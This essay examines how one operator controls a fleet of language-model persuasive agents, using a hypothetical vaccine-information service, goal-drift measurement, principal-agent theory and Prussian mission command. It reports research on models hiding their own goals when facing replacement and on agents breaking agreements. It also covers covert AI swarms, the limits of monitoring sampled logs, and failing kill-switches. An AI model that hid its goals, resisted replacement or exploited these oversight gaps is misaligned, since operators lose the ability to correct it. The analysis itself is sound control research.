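# Control, coherence and reach when one operator runs many autonomous persuasive agents

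## What an operator of many persuasive agents is trying to control

A persuasive agent is a program, built on a large language model, that writes or talks to people to change what they believe or do. Health services, charities and political parties can use such programs openly. Governments and private firms can also use them in influence operations, which are organised attempts to shape public opinion, usually while hiding who is behind them. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the goal and runs the agents, and a fleet is all the agents that one operator runs toward one goal.

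Every operator of a fleet has to decide how much to delegate to each agent and how much to prescribe. An agent that picks its own arguments, examples and tone can deal with a wider range of people, but it can also contradict the other agents or drift from the goal. Armies, clandestine groups and election campaigns faced versions of this choice long before language models existed.

A hypothetical health agency runs 5,000 agents to answer the public's questions about a new vaccine. The agency wants more people to get vaccinated, but only through accurate answers about who can have the vaccine, where to get it, and what its side effects are. Its agents must pass personal medical questions to a nurse and must not pressure anyone. Smaller services of this kind exist. Croatia's public health institute and health ministry unveiled an assistant that answers questions about disease prevention over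 WhatsApp, according to Hina's *Croatia launches AI health assistant "ZdrAVKO" to improve public health literacy* (2026).

### How an agent works

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text, and on its own it only continues whatever text it receives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers turn a model into an agent by adding tools, such as a web browser or a memory, and the code that connects these to the model, so that it can plan and act with much less human help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

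The operator controls an agent mainly through the system prompt, standing instructions that the software places ahead of every conversation. The model reads them along with the person's question, the conversation so far and any tool results. All of this has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at one time. Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the window fills. Developers therefore summarise long conversations, or have the agent save notes outside the window and read them back later, which is what "memory" usually means here. The health agency's 5,000 agents may start out as exact copies, with the same model and system prompt, but after a month they differ because each has its own notes.

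Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Japanese-Language AI Agent System for Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Infoveillance and Public Communication*, built a chatbot that answers questions about the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer. For each question, the agent works out what information it lacks, picks one of five tools (research papers, official documents, news, social media posts, or small talk), searches, reviews what it found, and either searches again or writes a reply with references. Of the 139,803 documents in the database, 132,874 were posts from X, many presumably by people with no medical training. The operator leaves the agent to decide, for each question, whether to consult those posts or the health ministry.

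### Scripts and call centres

In older automated campaigns, people chose the messages in advance and software only delivered them. A scripted botnet is a set of accounts that post or repost fixed messages on a schedule. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, liken it to a megaphone repeating one script. Scripts also have lawful uses. In the trial behind *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, a phone app sent South Asian participants prewritten messages and reminders twice a week for four weeks. The operator of a script knows every sentence in advance, so the messages cannot drift or contradict one another unless the script does. However, a script cannot answer a question its writers did not foresee.

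A human call centre can answer such questions too, but its mistakes are distributed differently. Call-centre staff have different backgrounds and mostly make different mistakes. The agency's agents share a model, so they may share its errors. An error that all agents make in the same direction is a shared bias. Suppose the chance of a wrong answer to some question is 2 per cent. If 5,000 agents err independently, about 100 of them will be wrong, give or take 10. If they all err together, there is a 98 per cent chance that none is wrong and a 2 per cent chance that all 5,000 are. The average number of wrong answers is the same in both cases, but the second is far more dangerous. However, the agency can change a line in 5,000 system prompts within minutes, whereas retraining 5,000 people would take weeks.

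### What the agency can measure

The simplest measure of a fleet's conduct is the share of its messages that keep to the brief. At this scale, another language model usually judges each message. In the preprint *Japanese AI Agent System on Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), model judges scored replies from 0 to 5 on relevance, correctness and other points, and three experts scored 20 of the exchanges by hand as a check. Correctness averaged 4.90 and the quality of references 4.50. The standard deviation for references was 1.29, which is large for an average so close to the maximum and means that most replies did very well and a few did badly. An operator needs to know about those few, so the share of failures is more useful than the average. The test questions came from three volunteers playing members of the public, and real callers may be harder to answer.

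Even a small failure rate produces many bad replies in a large fleet. If each of the agency's agents sends 40 replies a day, the fleet sends 200,000, and a 1 per cent failure rate means 2,000 bad replies daily. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) reports a March 2026 test of four consumer chatbots on 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination. The best got 98 per cent right and the worst 86 per cent. Those rates would not carry over directly to agents that look up official documents and write free text, but they show how much the choice of model can affect accuracy.

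**Reach** is how many people, and how many different kinds of people, the fleet's messages get to. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal *Science*, note that in the Russian Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation of 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content. Counting messages delivered would have greatly overstated that campaign's reach. A large audience can also consist mostly of one kind of person. One way to measure its variety is to divide the audience into groups, take the share *p* of the people reached who belong to each group, and compute 1/Σ*p*², the "effective number" of groups. If ten regions are reached equally, the effective number is 10. If 91 per cent of the people reached live in one region and 1 per cent in each of the other nine, it is about 1.2, however many people are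 reached in total.

Reach is also distinct from persuasion. In *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention*, Lan, Zhu and Cheng (2026) studied the World Health Organization's chatbot Florence. People who thought the chatbot competent tended to see the organisation as more committed to dialogue, and people who saw the organisation that way were more inclined to get vaccinated. These are correlations, so people who already favoured vaccination may have liked the chatbot more.

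**Message coherence** is the degree to which the agents' messages support the same claims and do not contradict one another. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Liu and colleagues used lists of 2,048 numbers to find relevant documents. For two texts with embeddings *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is *a*·*b*/(|*a*||*b*|), which is close to 1 when the lists point in nearly the same direction. The agency could have all its agents answer one question and average the similarity over pairs, though it would use a sample because 5,000 agents form about 12.5 million pairs. But "The vaccine is safe in pregnancy" and "the vaccine is not safe in pregnancy" share nearly all their words and may score as very similar, while two sound answers in different styles may score as less similar. The agency can use similarity to flag odd replies, but to check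 coherence it has to extract the claims and compare them.

**Controllability** is how reliably the operator can set, observe and correct what the fleet does. The ISO/IEC technical specification TS 8200 (2024) covers similar ground for automated AI systems: whether one can observe a system's state, how control passes to someone else, and what the transfer requires. For the health agency, a good single measure is the time needed to correct an error. Suppose every agent gives outdated advice on pregnancy, the subject of 3 per cent of replies, or 250 an hour. If staff take eight hours to notice, two to agree on new wording and one to send it out, 2,750 people get the wrong advice. Most of the delay comes from noticing, which is typical of a fleet that can update itself almost at once. Arguably, the measure should also include the time until those people have heard the right answer, which takes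 longer.

### Drift, error and intended variation

**Goal drift** is a lasting departure of an agent's or fleet's behaviour from the goal it was given. Not every odd reply is a case of it. Suppose people ask the agency's agents where to get the vaccine and whether it has side effects. The standard answer is that any pharmacy gives it in one visit, and that a sore arm and perhaps a slight fever may follow. Three agents depart from it:

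- "Your family doctor can give it to you in one visit; pharmacies in your region don't offer it. Expect a sore arm and perhaps a slight fever."
- "Any pharmacy can give it to you, but you'll need two visits. Expect a sore arm and perhaps a slight fever."
- "Any pharmacy can give it to you in one visit. The side effects are nothing to think about. Shall I book you in for this afternoon?"

The reply about the family doctor is intended variation. Rules differ from place to place, and *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* stresses that vaccine advice has to be specific to the jurisdiction. An agency that penalized every difference in wording would also penalize correct answers.

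The reply about two visits is a random error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that language models can give different outputs to identical inputs. The same agent will probably say "one visit" if someone asks again.

If the agent keeps making offers like the one of an appointment this afternoon, that is goal drift, even if every fact in them is true. The agent has stopped informing people and started pursuing bookings as an end in themselves, when the agency wanted them as a means to its own goal. This may have happened because the agent's notes record that cheerful replies led to more bookings.

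A single reply rarely shows which of these has happened. The agency has to ask the same agent the question many times, then ask fresh copies with the same system prompt and an empty memory. A random error appears in only some of the replies, while drift persists in the old agent and is absent from the fresh copies. If the fresh copies all make the same mistake, the cause is a shared bias or a bad instruction, which the agency can detect only by comparing the replies with the official guidance.

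*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to score this kind of comparison. It defines drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time, and measures it against a baseline run of the same agent without competing pressures. In the report's simulated stock-trading task, an agent that puts 80 per cent of its budget into investments that fit its goal in the baseline run, but only 60 per cent under pressure, has a drift score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The agency could do the same with replies. If fresh copies keep to the brief in 97 per cent of test replies and month-old agents in 91 per cent, drift is 0.06. Both groups must get the same questions, or the older agents may look worse only because their questions were harder.

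### The means of control

An operator can act on a fleet in four ways: by instructions given beforehand, by monitoring, by correction, and through communication among the agents.

Instructions are the easiest control to apply. Anthropic warns engineers against both long chains of if-then rules, which break when something unforeseen comes up, and guidance so vague that the agent has nothing definite to follow. For the health agency, a list of approved sentences would bring back the script's limits, while "encourage vaccination" would make the bookings problem likely. A sensible brief specifies the facts and prohibitions and leaves tone, order and examples to the agent.

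The less the brief prescribes, the more the operator depends on monitoring. A companion text to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to log what an agent received, which tools it used, what it produced and, where possible, its reasoning. Logs help only if someone examines them. Suppose the agency's staff read 1,000 replies a day, drawn at random from the 200,000. About 30 will be on pregnancy, so staff should notice an error on that topic on the first day if all the agents share it. If a single agent drifts, staff will read only one of its replies every five days on average, because it sends 40 a day, and one reply is not enough to tell drift from chance. Random sampling is therefore better at finding faults across the whole fleet than faults in one agent. Human attention is also a weak point. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026)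 argues that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that current ways of building agents make the overseer's job harder.

Correction means changing an agent's prompt, wiping its memory, restoring an earlier version or switching it off. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that kill-switches and rollbacks may fail when agents act quickly and irreversibly in new situations. Persuasion is irreversible in a limited but important way, because the agency cannot unsend an agent's replies by restoring an earlier version of it.

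Agents can communicate through an orchestrator, a central program or agent that collects reports and issues instructions, or directly with one another. If one agent finds a good answer to a new rumour about the vaccine, the other 4,999 can have it within a minute, but a bad answer can spread just as quickly. The companion text to the Singapore Consensus treats errors that build up and cascade through agents' interactions as a separate source of failure, and says operators should test for them even when every agent has passed on its own. Goal drift may also spread this way, since *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that agents which resisted direct pressure often adopted the drift in a weaker agent's record.

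### The swarm claim

The *Science* article is the best-known account of what a fleet might become if its operator used all this covertly. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keeps persistent identities and memory, coordinates toward shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapts in real time to engagement and human responses, operates with minimal human oversight, and can work across platforms. Apart from the word "malicious", almost all of this definition could also fit the health agency. The agency differs in that it says who it is, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that openly disclosed AI tools that impersonate nobody might widen civic participation.

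The article also says that a single operator could run thousands of personas, each of which adapts to its own surroundings and synchronises with a hub from time to time. It argues that such a fleet blurs the line between central command and emergent behaviour, meaning order that arises among the agents themselves. If that is right, the fleet would hold together only partly because of the operator's instructions. The article gives no experiment or citation for this claim. Co-author Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist, points in a press release from City St George's, University of London, to earlier work in which AI agents formed shared conventions without central control. That work supports the claim that order can emerge among agents, but it doesn't show emergent order combined with central command.

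The article also leaves unclear for whom the line blurs. It is mainly concerned with defenders, who see accounts behaving alike and cannot trace any orders. Their difficulty is real, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) describes telling deliberate coordination from spontaneous convergence as an open problem of method. The operator, however, has the logs and knows what it ordered. A follow-up by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), is more careful. It warns against confusing coordination with autonomy and describes four levels of increasing autonomy: people using AI to write content, coordinated personas under human direction, agents that adapt with less supervision, and swarms that revise their own intermediate goals. It calls the last level speculative and reports no clear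 evidence that fully autonomous swarms yet operate at scale.

The health agency could test the claim by synchronising some groups of agents every hour, some every week and some never, while letting the agents in each group talk to one another. It could then track coherence and the time needed to correct an error. If central command holds the fleet together, the agents' claims should drift apart between synchronisations and converge again after each one. If the order is emergent, claims should stay close even in the groups that never synchronise, perhaps around a position that nobody at the agency chose, and corrections from the centre should wear off. The agency would also need a group of agents that neither synchronise nor talk to each other. All the agents run on one model and may agree for that reason alone, so without this group the agency could easily mistake a shared bias for emergent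 order.

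## Formal models of delegation, coordination and monitoring

Economists treat the operator's choice as a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, gives a task to an agent, usually a person, who knows more about it and may want something different. Agency loss is the gap between what the principal wanted and what it gets. Economists developed the theory mainly for firms, and others have since applied it to terrorist groups and, recently, to language models.

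Agency loss has two classic sources. In adverse selection, the agent hides its characteristics before the principal hires it, as when a seller conceals a used car's defects. In moral hazard, the agent hides its actions afterwards. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine. A miner who works hard has a two-in-three chance of a find worth $2,000, and one who slacks has a one-in-three chance. Without a find, the mine yields $500. The owner cannot see how hard the miner works, so on a fixed wage the miner slacks and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A bonus of $100 per find gets the miner to work hard and raises that profit to about $1,433.

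The bonus works because the miner wants money. Much of the theory relies on such motives, so each result below needs checking before a health agency applies it to 5,000 copies of a language model.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the model, a principal and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and thorough investigation is a burden to both. The principal gains *B* from the principal's favourite project and, on average, α*B* from the subordinate's favourite, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests agree.

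A principal who keeps formal authority picks their preferred option when informed, and otherwise approves whatever the subordinate proposes. Before the cost of investigating, the principal's expected payoff is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. Under delegation, an informed subordinate decides, and the principal's expected payoff is *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*.

Aghion and Tirole show that delegation makes the subordinate investigate more, because the principal can no longer overrule the subordinate's choice, but the principal loses some control. Suppose each side's preferred project is worth 1 to that side and 0.6 to the other. Investigating with effort *E* reduces the principal's payoff by *E*², and investigating with effort *e* reduces the subordinate's by 0.6*e*². If the principal keeps authority, *e* is 0.56 and the principal's net gain is 0.44. If the principal delegates, *e* rises to 0.78 and the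 principal's net gain to 0.48.

All of that advantage comes from the extra effort. For fixed *e* and *E*, keeping authority is better for the principal by *eE*(1 − α)*B*, since the right to decide matters only when both sides know the facts and disagree. In the example, had *e* stayed at 0.56, delegation would have cut the principal's gain to 0.38. There is no obvious reason why a language model would study an audience less carefully because the agency might overrule it. Aghion and Tirole's other argument for delegation, that people accept lower pay for a job with more freedom, does not apply to a language model either. Under their model, the agency should therefore keep the right to overrule its agents.

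Using that right is harder. An overloaded principal can't investigate much and approves most proposals unseen. If the agency's staff read one message in a hundred, the agents have real authority over the other 99, regardless of the formal rules. In the model, urgency also shifts real authority to the agents, and people who ask a chatbot a question expect a reply in seconds. Aghion and Tirole find that some overload is optimal in a firm because it makes a promise not to interfere believable, but overload is only a drawback for a fleet that needs no such promise.

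They also describe contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without approval and the principal can step in later at some cost. A fleet would normally run in much the same way. The principal should step in only when the damage exceeds the cost of reversal, which is high once people have read a message. The agency might therefore require approval before agents give advice on pregnancy, but check answers about opening hours afterwards.

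The division of authority can also change over time. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) builds on Aghion and Tirole and proposes continuously adjusting an AI system's authority as evidence about its performance comes in. A fleet of copies produces this evidence quickly because each copy's record is informative about the others, though the record becomes less informative after the vendor changes the model.

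### Delegating or asking for reports

The agency could also have each agent report what its audience worries about and let an orchestrator write the messages. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by asking it for information, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

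Delegating can work better than asking for a report because a biased agent distorts its reports, and the principal knows it. Dessein builds on a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which the agent can report anything without penalty and the principal cannot verify it. Suppose the best message is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The agent knows the number but always wants the message to be 0.1 higher. If the principal's loss is the squared distance from the best message, delegating loses 0.1², or 0.01. If the principal asks for the number instead, the agent has a motive to inflate it. The most informative report the principal can believe is "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". If the principal then chooses the middle of the reported range, the average loss is about 0.031, roughly three times the loss from delegating.

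With a bias of 0.3, the principal cannot believe anything the agent reports, so it does best by choosing 0.5 every time. The loss is then 0.083, compared with 0.09 under delegation, which means the principal should keep control.

In this example, delegation works better than relying on reports whenever the reports could carry any information. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* shows that an intermediary can reverse that result. If a junior official reports to a minister through a senior official with the opposite bias, the senior official's filtering can make the reports more useful, and for some degrees of disagreement delegation works less well than relying on them.

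People also distort information less than the theory assumes. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which one of three projects had to be chosen and only the worker knew which of four situations applied. In three of them the manager and worker wanted the same project, and in the fourth their interests were opposed. The manager could decide after hearing from the worker, or delegate the choice with the option of excluding some projects. In theory, a manager who delegates should give full freedom if the chance of agreement exceeds 70 per cent, exclude the riskiest project between about 52 and 70 per cent, and leave only one project below that. Managers imposed tighter limits when interests were less aligned, but they often kept authority, and whether they delegated at all had no clear relation to alignment.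 Keeping authority worked tolerably well because workers almost always reported truthfully when interests agreed.

Dessein's argument for delegation applies to a fleet only if the agents slant their reports to get their way, and an agent with no stake in the outcome has no reason to do so. However, an honest agent can still be wrong. If the model overestimates how much people worry about side effects, the mistake will appear in its reports just as it would in its messages. There are still reasons to delegate to honest agents, because reports leave out detail and waiting for an orchestrator takes time.

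Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This result applies to agents that have their own interests and can shape their proposals to get past the veto. An agency whose agents do not do this loses little by keeping a veto.

### Adapting and coordinating

So far each decision has stood alone, but a fleet's messages also have to fit together. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, model a firm with two divisions. Each division's manager alone knows its local conditions, θ₁ or θ₂, and the firm must take one decision for each, *d*₁ and *d*₂. Division 1 loses

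(*d*₁ − θ₁)² + δ(*d*₁ − *d*₂)²,

and division 2 loses the mirror image. The first term is the cost of adapting badly to local conditions, the second is the cost of the two decisions not matching, and δ sets how much matching matters. For the health agency, the decisions could be how prominently to discuss side effects in two regions. Each manager gives weight λ to their own division and 1 − λ to the other, with λ between ½ and 1.

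The managers can talk to each other and then each take one decision, or they can both report to a headquarters that takes both. Alonso and colleagues prove that leaving the decisions to the managers can be better even when matching matters a great deal. Let λ be the managers' bias toward their own divisions and δ the importance of matching. If λ is below 17/28, or about 0.61, the managers should decide for any finite δ. They should also decide for any λ if δ is small enough. Headquarters does better only when matching is important and the managers are strongly biased.

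The result depends on how honestly the managers communicate. As matching becomes more important, headquarters pays less attention to local conditions, so each manager exaggerates more to be heard. The managers, by contrast, become more willing to listen to each other, which gives them less reason to exaggerate. If they weigh their own division three times as heavily as the other (λ = 0.75), raising δ from 0.5 to 5 increases the share of the variation in local conditions lost in reports to headquarters from about 5 to 9 per cent, while the share lost between the managers falls from about 14 to 11 per cent. Headquarters still learns more than the managers learn from each other, but its advantage shrinks.

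At λ = ½ nobody exaggerates, and both structures do equally well. Copies of one model with the same instructions should be close to this case. The agency's choice between an orchestrator and direct talk among agents then depends on how easily each structure moves and processes information. Alonso and colleagues leave that question to team theory, an older literature that assumes everyone shares the same goal.

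The agency could accidentally reintroduce the bias by scoring each agent on results in the agent's own region, or by letting each agent's notes record only what worked there. The agents may then start to behave like division managers with λ near 1.

### A worked example

A simpler calculation combines adaptation, bias and incoherence. Suppose each audience's best message is a point on some scale, and these points have variance *s*² across audiences. A fixed script aimed at the average audience then loses *s*² per message on average.

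A delegated agent aims at each audience's own best message. It misses by a constant amount *b*, its bias, and by a random amount with variance *t*². The agents' messages now differ from one another with variance *s*² + *t*², and each unit of that variance costs *k*, because people in different regions compare what they heard. The loss from delegation is

*b*² + *t*² + *k*(*s*² + *t*²).

With *s*² = 4, *b* = 1, *t*² = 0.5 and *k* = 0.25, the loss is 1 + 0.5 + 1.125 = 2.625 under delegation and 4 under the script. If *b* rises to 1.6, the loss under delegation rises to 4.185, so the script is better.

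In general, delegation is better than the script if *b*² is less than (1 − *k*)*s*² − (1 + *k*)*t*². With these numbers, the bias has to stay below about 1.54. If *k* is below 1, the agency can tolerate more bias when audiences differ more. If *k* is 1 or more, the script is always better, because adaptation loses at least as much through incoherence as it gains. *k* is probably very high for simple facts, such as the number of doses, and may be close to zero for tone and examples.

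The agency can also choose something in between. Let each agent move only a fraction *g* of the way from the script to the message that it judges best. The loss becomes

(1 − *g*)²*s*² + *g*²[*b*² + *t*² + *k*(*s*² + *t*²)].

At *b* = 1.6, where the script beat full delegation, the best *g* is about 0.49 and the loss falls to 2.05, roughly half the loss under either the script or full delegation. At *b* = 1, the best *g* is 0.60 and the loss is 1.58. Both results assume that the bias shrinks with the agent's freedom. If the bias stayed at 1.6 however little freedom the agent had, the best loss would be 3.72, barely better than the script. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether the agency's limits restrain the bias itself or only the variety of the messages.

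### Why a larger fleet does not remove shared bias

Large numbers usually help when errors are random. Suppose each of *N* agents makes an error with variance *t*², and *r* is the correlation between any two agents' errors. The variance of the fleet's average error is

*t*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*).

For *N* = 5,000 and *t*² = 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.0001 if the errors are independent (*r* = 0). If *r* = 0.2, it is about 0.1, a thousand times as large. Adding more agents hardly reduces it, because it cannot fall below *rt*². With *r* = 0.2, the average of 5,000 agents is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones.

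The constant bias *b* does not appear in the formula. If every agent plays down side effects by the same amount, the fleet's average is off by that amount, whether there are five agents or 5,000. Random errors cancel only in the fleet's overall influence on public opinion, so a person who talks to one agent still gets that agent's full error.

The agency may not be able to remove the bias with instructions. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an organisation which rents a commercial model inherits limits from the vendor's alignment training, which steers the model toward values such as honesty and harm avoidance. Park models the limit as a budget for how far prompts can move the model's recommendations from their usual pattern, measured in nats, a unit of difference between probability distributions. Reversing a model's preference takes a budget of at least 0.51 nats if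 it favours one option 90 per cent of the time, and at least 2.76 nats if it favours that option 99.9 per cent of the time.

Park tested this with 20 two-option decisions. Alignment training made Meta's Llama model much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason to, and leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. The tests concerned management decisions, so we cannot infer from them how large *b* would be for vaccine messages. Park leaves out organisations that host a model and control its alignment themselves. All others fix part of the bias when they choose a vendor. Using models from several vendors could lower *r* and might cancel some biases, but would probably make the messages less coherent.

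### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a fleet sends 100,000 messages a day and 500 of them (0.5 per cent) are off message. If staff check a random 1 per cent, they read 1,000 messages, find about 5 of the 500 and miss about 495.

Checking every message is unrealistic. At one minute per message, checking the sample takes about 17 hours of work a day, and checking all 100,000 would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that how many AI agents one person can reliably oversee is an open question, and that the answer will probably depend on the task. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that ordinary monitoring might fail altogether if agents work at unprecedented speed and scale.

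Random checks are more useful for estimating the failure rate than for catching failures, and one day's checks give only a rough estimate. If the agency expects 5 finds a day, it will see 10 or more by chance about one day in thirty, so a single day with 10 finds is weak evidence that the failure rate has doubled. Over a week, it would expect about 35 finds at the old rate and 70 at the doubled rate, which are easy to tell apart.

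Choosing what to read helps more. If a screening program picks the 1,000 messages most likely to be off message, and these include 60 per cent of all the bad ones, the same staff would find 300 bad messages instead of 5. But if the program runs on the same model as the agents, it may miss the errors they share, so the agency would still need people to read some messages at random.

Rare checks work better on people than on artificial agents, because people can fear them. A tax authority audits few returns, but a heavy enough fine makes cheating unattractive even at a 1 per cent risk of being caught. Aghion and Tirole point out that more checking always improves behaviour in monitoring models of this type, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing. The agency cannot deter an agent that has no money or job to lose, at least not in the same way. But finding one error can be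 much more useful than it would be in an office, because the agency can correct a shared error in every agent at once.

### What carries over from people to copies of one model

The models assume certain things about agents that were reasonable for employees. Some hold for copies of one language model and others do not:

| Assumption | Human agents | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Private interests | Holds. People want income, ease and promotion. | Doubtful. Training or accumulated notes can still pull agents away from the goal. |
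| Response to pay | Holds. Bonuses and dismissal change effort. | Mostly fails. Payment goes to the vendor. |
| Private information | Holds. Much of what people know and do stays hidden. | Partly holds. The operator can keep logs, but has too many to read and cannot easily interpret the model's inner workings. |
| Costly communication | Holds. Reports and meetings take hours. | Partly holds. Sending text is cheap, but an agent can use only a limited amount at once. |
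| Differing character | Holds. Each recruit is different, and employers find out late. | Mostly fails at the start, since the operator can test one copy. Separate memories make the copies differ later. |

Researchers who apply principal-agent theory to AI agents disagree most about whether the agents have interests of their own. Rauba and colleagues argue that systems of several language-model agents should count as principal-agent problems in the full sense, because a supervising agent cannot see everything its subordinates have read, cannot interpret their internal parameters, and often does not see their reasoning. They also cite evidence that models can acquire their own goals and hide them. Much of that evidence comes from simulations in which a model faced a conflict of goals or learned that it was about to be replaced, and an agent that answers questions about vaccines would seldom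 be in either position. *Intelligent AI Delegation* takes nearly the opposite view, that most present systems arguably have no hidden agenda, though they can still behave in ways their users do not want.

*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) avoids the dispute by not assuming that agents have intentions or preferences. It treats a shopping agent as a function from inputs to recommendations, and examines whether the agent recommends more expensive products to users it infers are wealthy, even when they have told it not to. This is the most practical approach for a fleet. An agent that keeps offering appointments causes agency loss, which the agency can measure without settling whether the agent "wants" bookings.

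Motives do matter when the agency chooses a remedy. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) assumes that agents maximise the user's payment minus the cost of the work, and recommends paying for results. It acknowledges that this partly conflates agents with the companies that provide them. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) also traces moral hazard to billing, since an agent paid for the amount of computing it uses has little reason to do the task well and cheaply. It therefore derives a payment that depends on results. Such contracts could help the agency if it buys its fleet as a service. They would give the seller a reason to deliver results, but would not by themselves stop an agent from drifting mid-conversation.

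Whether incentives can work on the model itself is partly an empirical question. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent can act on it, and proposes measuring the agent's response before relying on it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which models changed their behaviour depending on the contract and on how much others could observe, although a model's earlier alignment training sometimes overrode what the user wanted. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents broke agreements when it suited them. Prohibitions and the prospect of repeated dealings made this less common but often reduced performance substantially. The paper concludes that robust compliance will need real institutional incentives. That conclusion applies much less to a fleet with a single owner, where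 no agent gains anything by breaking an agreement.

Park has a different objection to the standard theory, which assumes that the principal can redesign the agent's incentives and limits. An organisation that rents a model can do this only in part. Park calls this arrangement stacked delegation. The agency would answer to the public for advice whose limits it did not fully set.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that a principal can rationally delegate particular kinds of decision to an agent whose values differ moderately from its own, if the agent is accurate enough or can do enough that the principal cannot. It also shows that delegating every possible decision is rational only if their values match almost perfectly. The health agency could reasonably fix the wording on doses and pregnancy and let its agents choose examples and tone for each audience.

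## Military evidence: mission command

In mission command, a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates choose the means. It is probably the most developed attempt to have thousands of people act independently toward one goal. The evidence comes from orders, letters, doctrine manuals and campaign histories. These show how delegation worked in particular cases, but seldom how the same army would have performed under tighter control.

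### From Prussia to current doctrine

The German term *Auftragstaktik* joins the words for "task" and "tactics", though it refers to a style of leadership. Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* dates the style's beginnings to 1858, when Prince William became regent of Prussia. In a cabinet order that December, William instructed generals to oppose premature intervention by superiors, because it spoiled officers' pleasure in their work and kept them from learning independence. New breech-loading rifles also made dense columns too vulnerable, and once troops spread out, more depended on middle- and lower-ranking officers.

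In Prussia's wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870–71, junior officers often acted without waiting for orders and sometimes made up for their superiors' mistakes. But practice was uneven. On the eve of the battle of Gravelotte in 1870, General von Goeben wrote that he had to keep telling subordinate generals to act independently. Opponents of the reform, known as normal-tacticians, wanted fixed formations and procedures. They feared that units acting on their own judgement could not mass their fire, which was in effect a worry about coherence. The army adopted the reformers' principles in its 1888 field manual, but the dispute continued into the next century.

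The American, British and Israeli armies adopted mission command in the 1980s and 1990s. According to Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011), the Americans and British wanted to offset the Soviet army's greater numbers, and found a way to do so in the German army of the Second World War. The U.S. Army sets out its version in the doctrine manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019).

### Intent, orders and initiative

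Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, the key tasks for the whole force, and the end state (the conditions that should exist when the operation is over). According to the U.S. Army manual, an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and soldiers two levels of command down should be able to remember it. Mission orders then give each unit a task and the reason for it, but not the method.

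Disciplined initiative is the duty to act when orders no longer fit the situation. Subordinates follow the plan until they see that it no longer makes sense. They must then consider whether the benefit of departing from it outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation. If it does, they do what serves the commander's intent and report the change when they can.

The health agency with 5,000 agents might write its intent like this: "We want more people to choose vaccination because they understand the facts. Answer accurately, pass personal medical questions to a nurse, and pressure no one. We have succeeded when people know whether they can have the vaccine, where to get it and what to expect." An agent that kept pushing appointments would violate this intent, though arguably not a bare instruction to encourage vaccination. The agents can also reason from the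 intent when a new rumour appears.

The manual advises commanders to tighten control when units must coordinate closely, when risk is high, or when training and trust are weak. An air assault, for example, needs precise timing while the troops fly in and land, but much less detailed orders for the fighting on the ground. Similarly, the agency might prescribe every sentence on the day of a vaccine recall and loosen its instructions a week later.

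Trust and shared training help officers fill in what their orders leave out. According to *The Case of the Prussian General Staff*, the nineteenth-century Prussian army chose 120 young officers a year for its war academy by competitive examination, and only about 40 finished the course. The aim was a staff of interchangeable officers. A commander could then leave many details out of his orders and still know roughly how any of these officers would fill them in.

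### Two ways to deal with uncertainty

Van Creveld's *Command in War*, the standard historical work on the subject, follows command from ancient Greece to Vietnam and finds an endless search for certainty. In van Creveld's view, an organisation that lacks the information it needs for a task can either process more information or redesign itself and the task so that it needs less.

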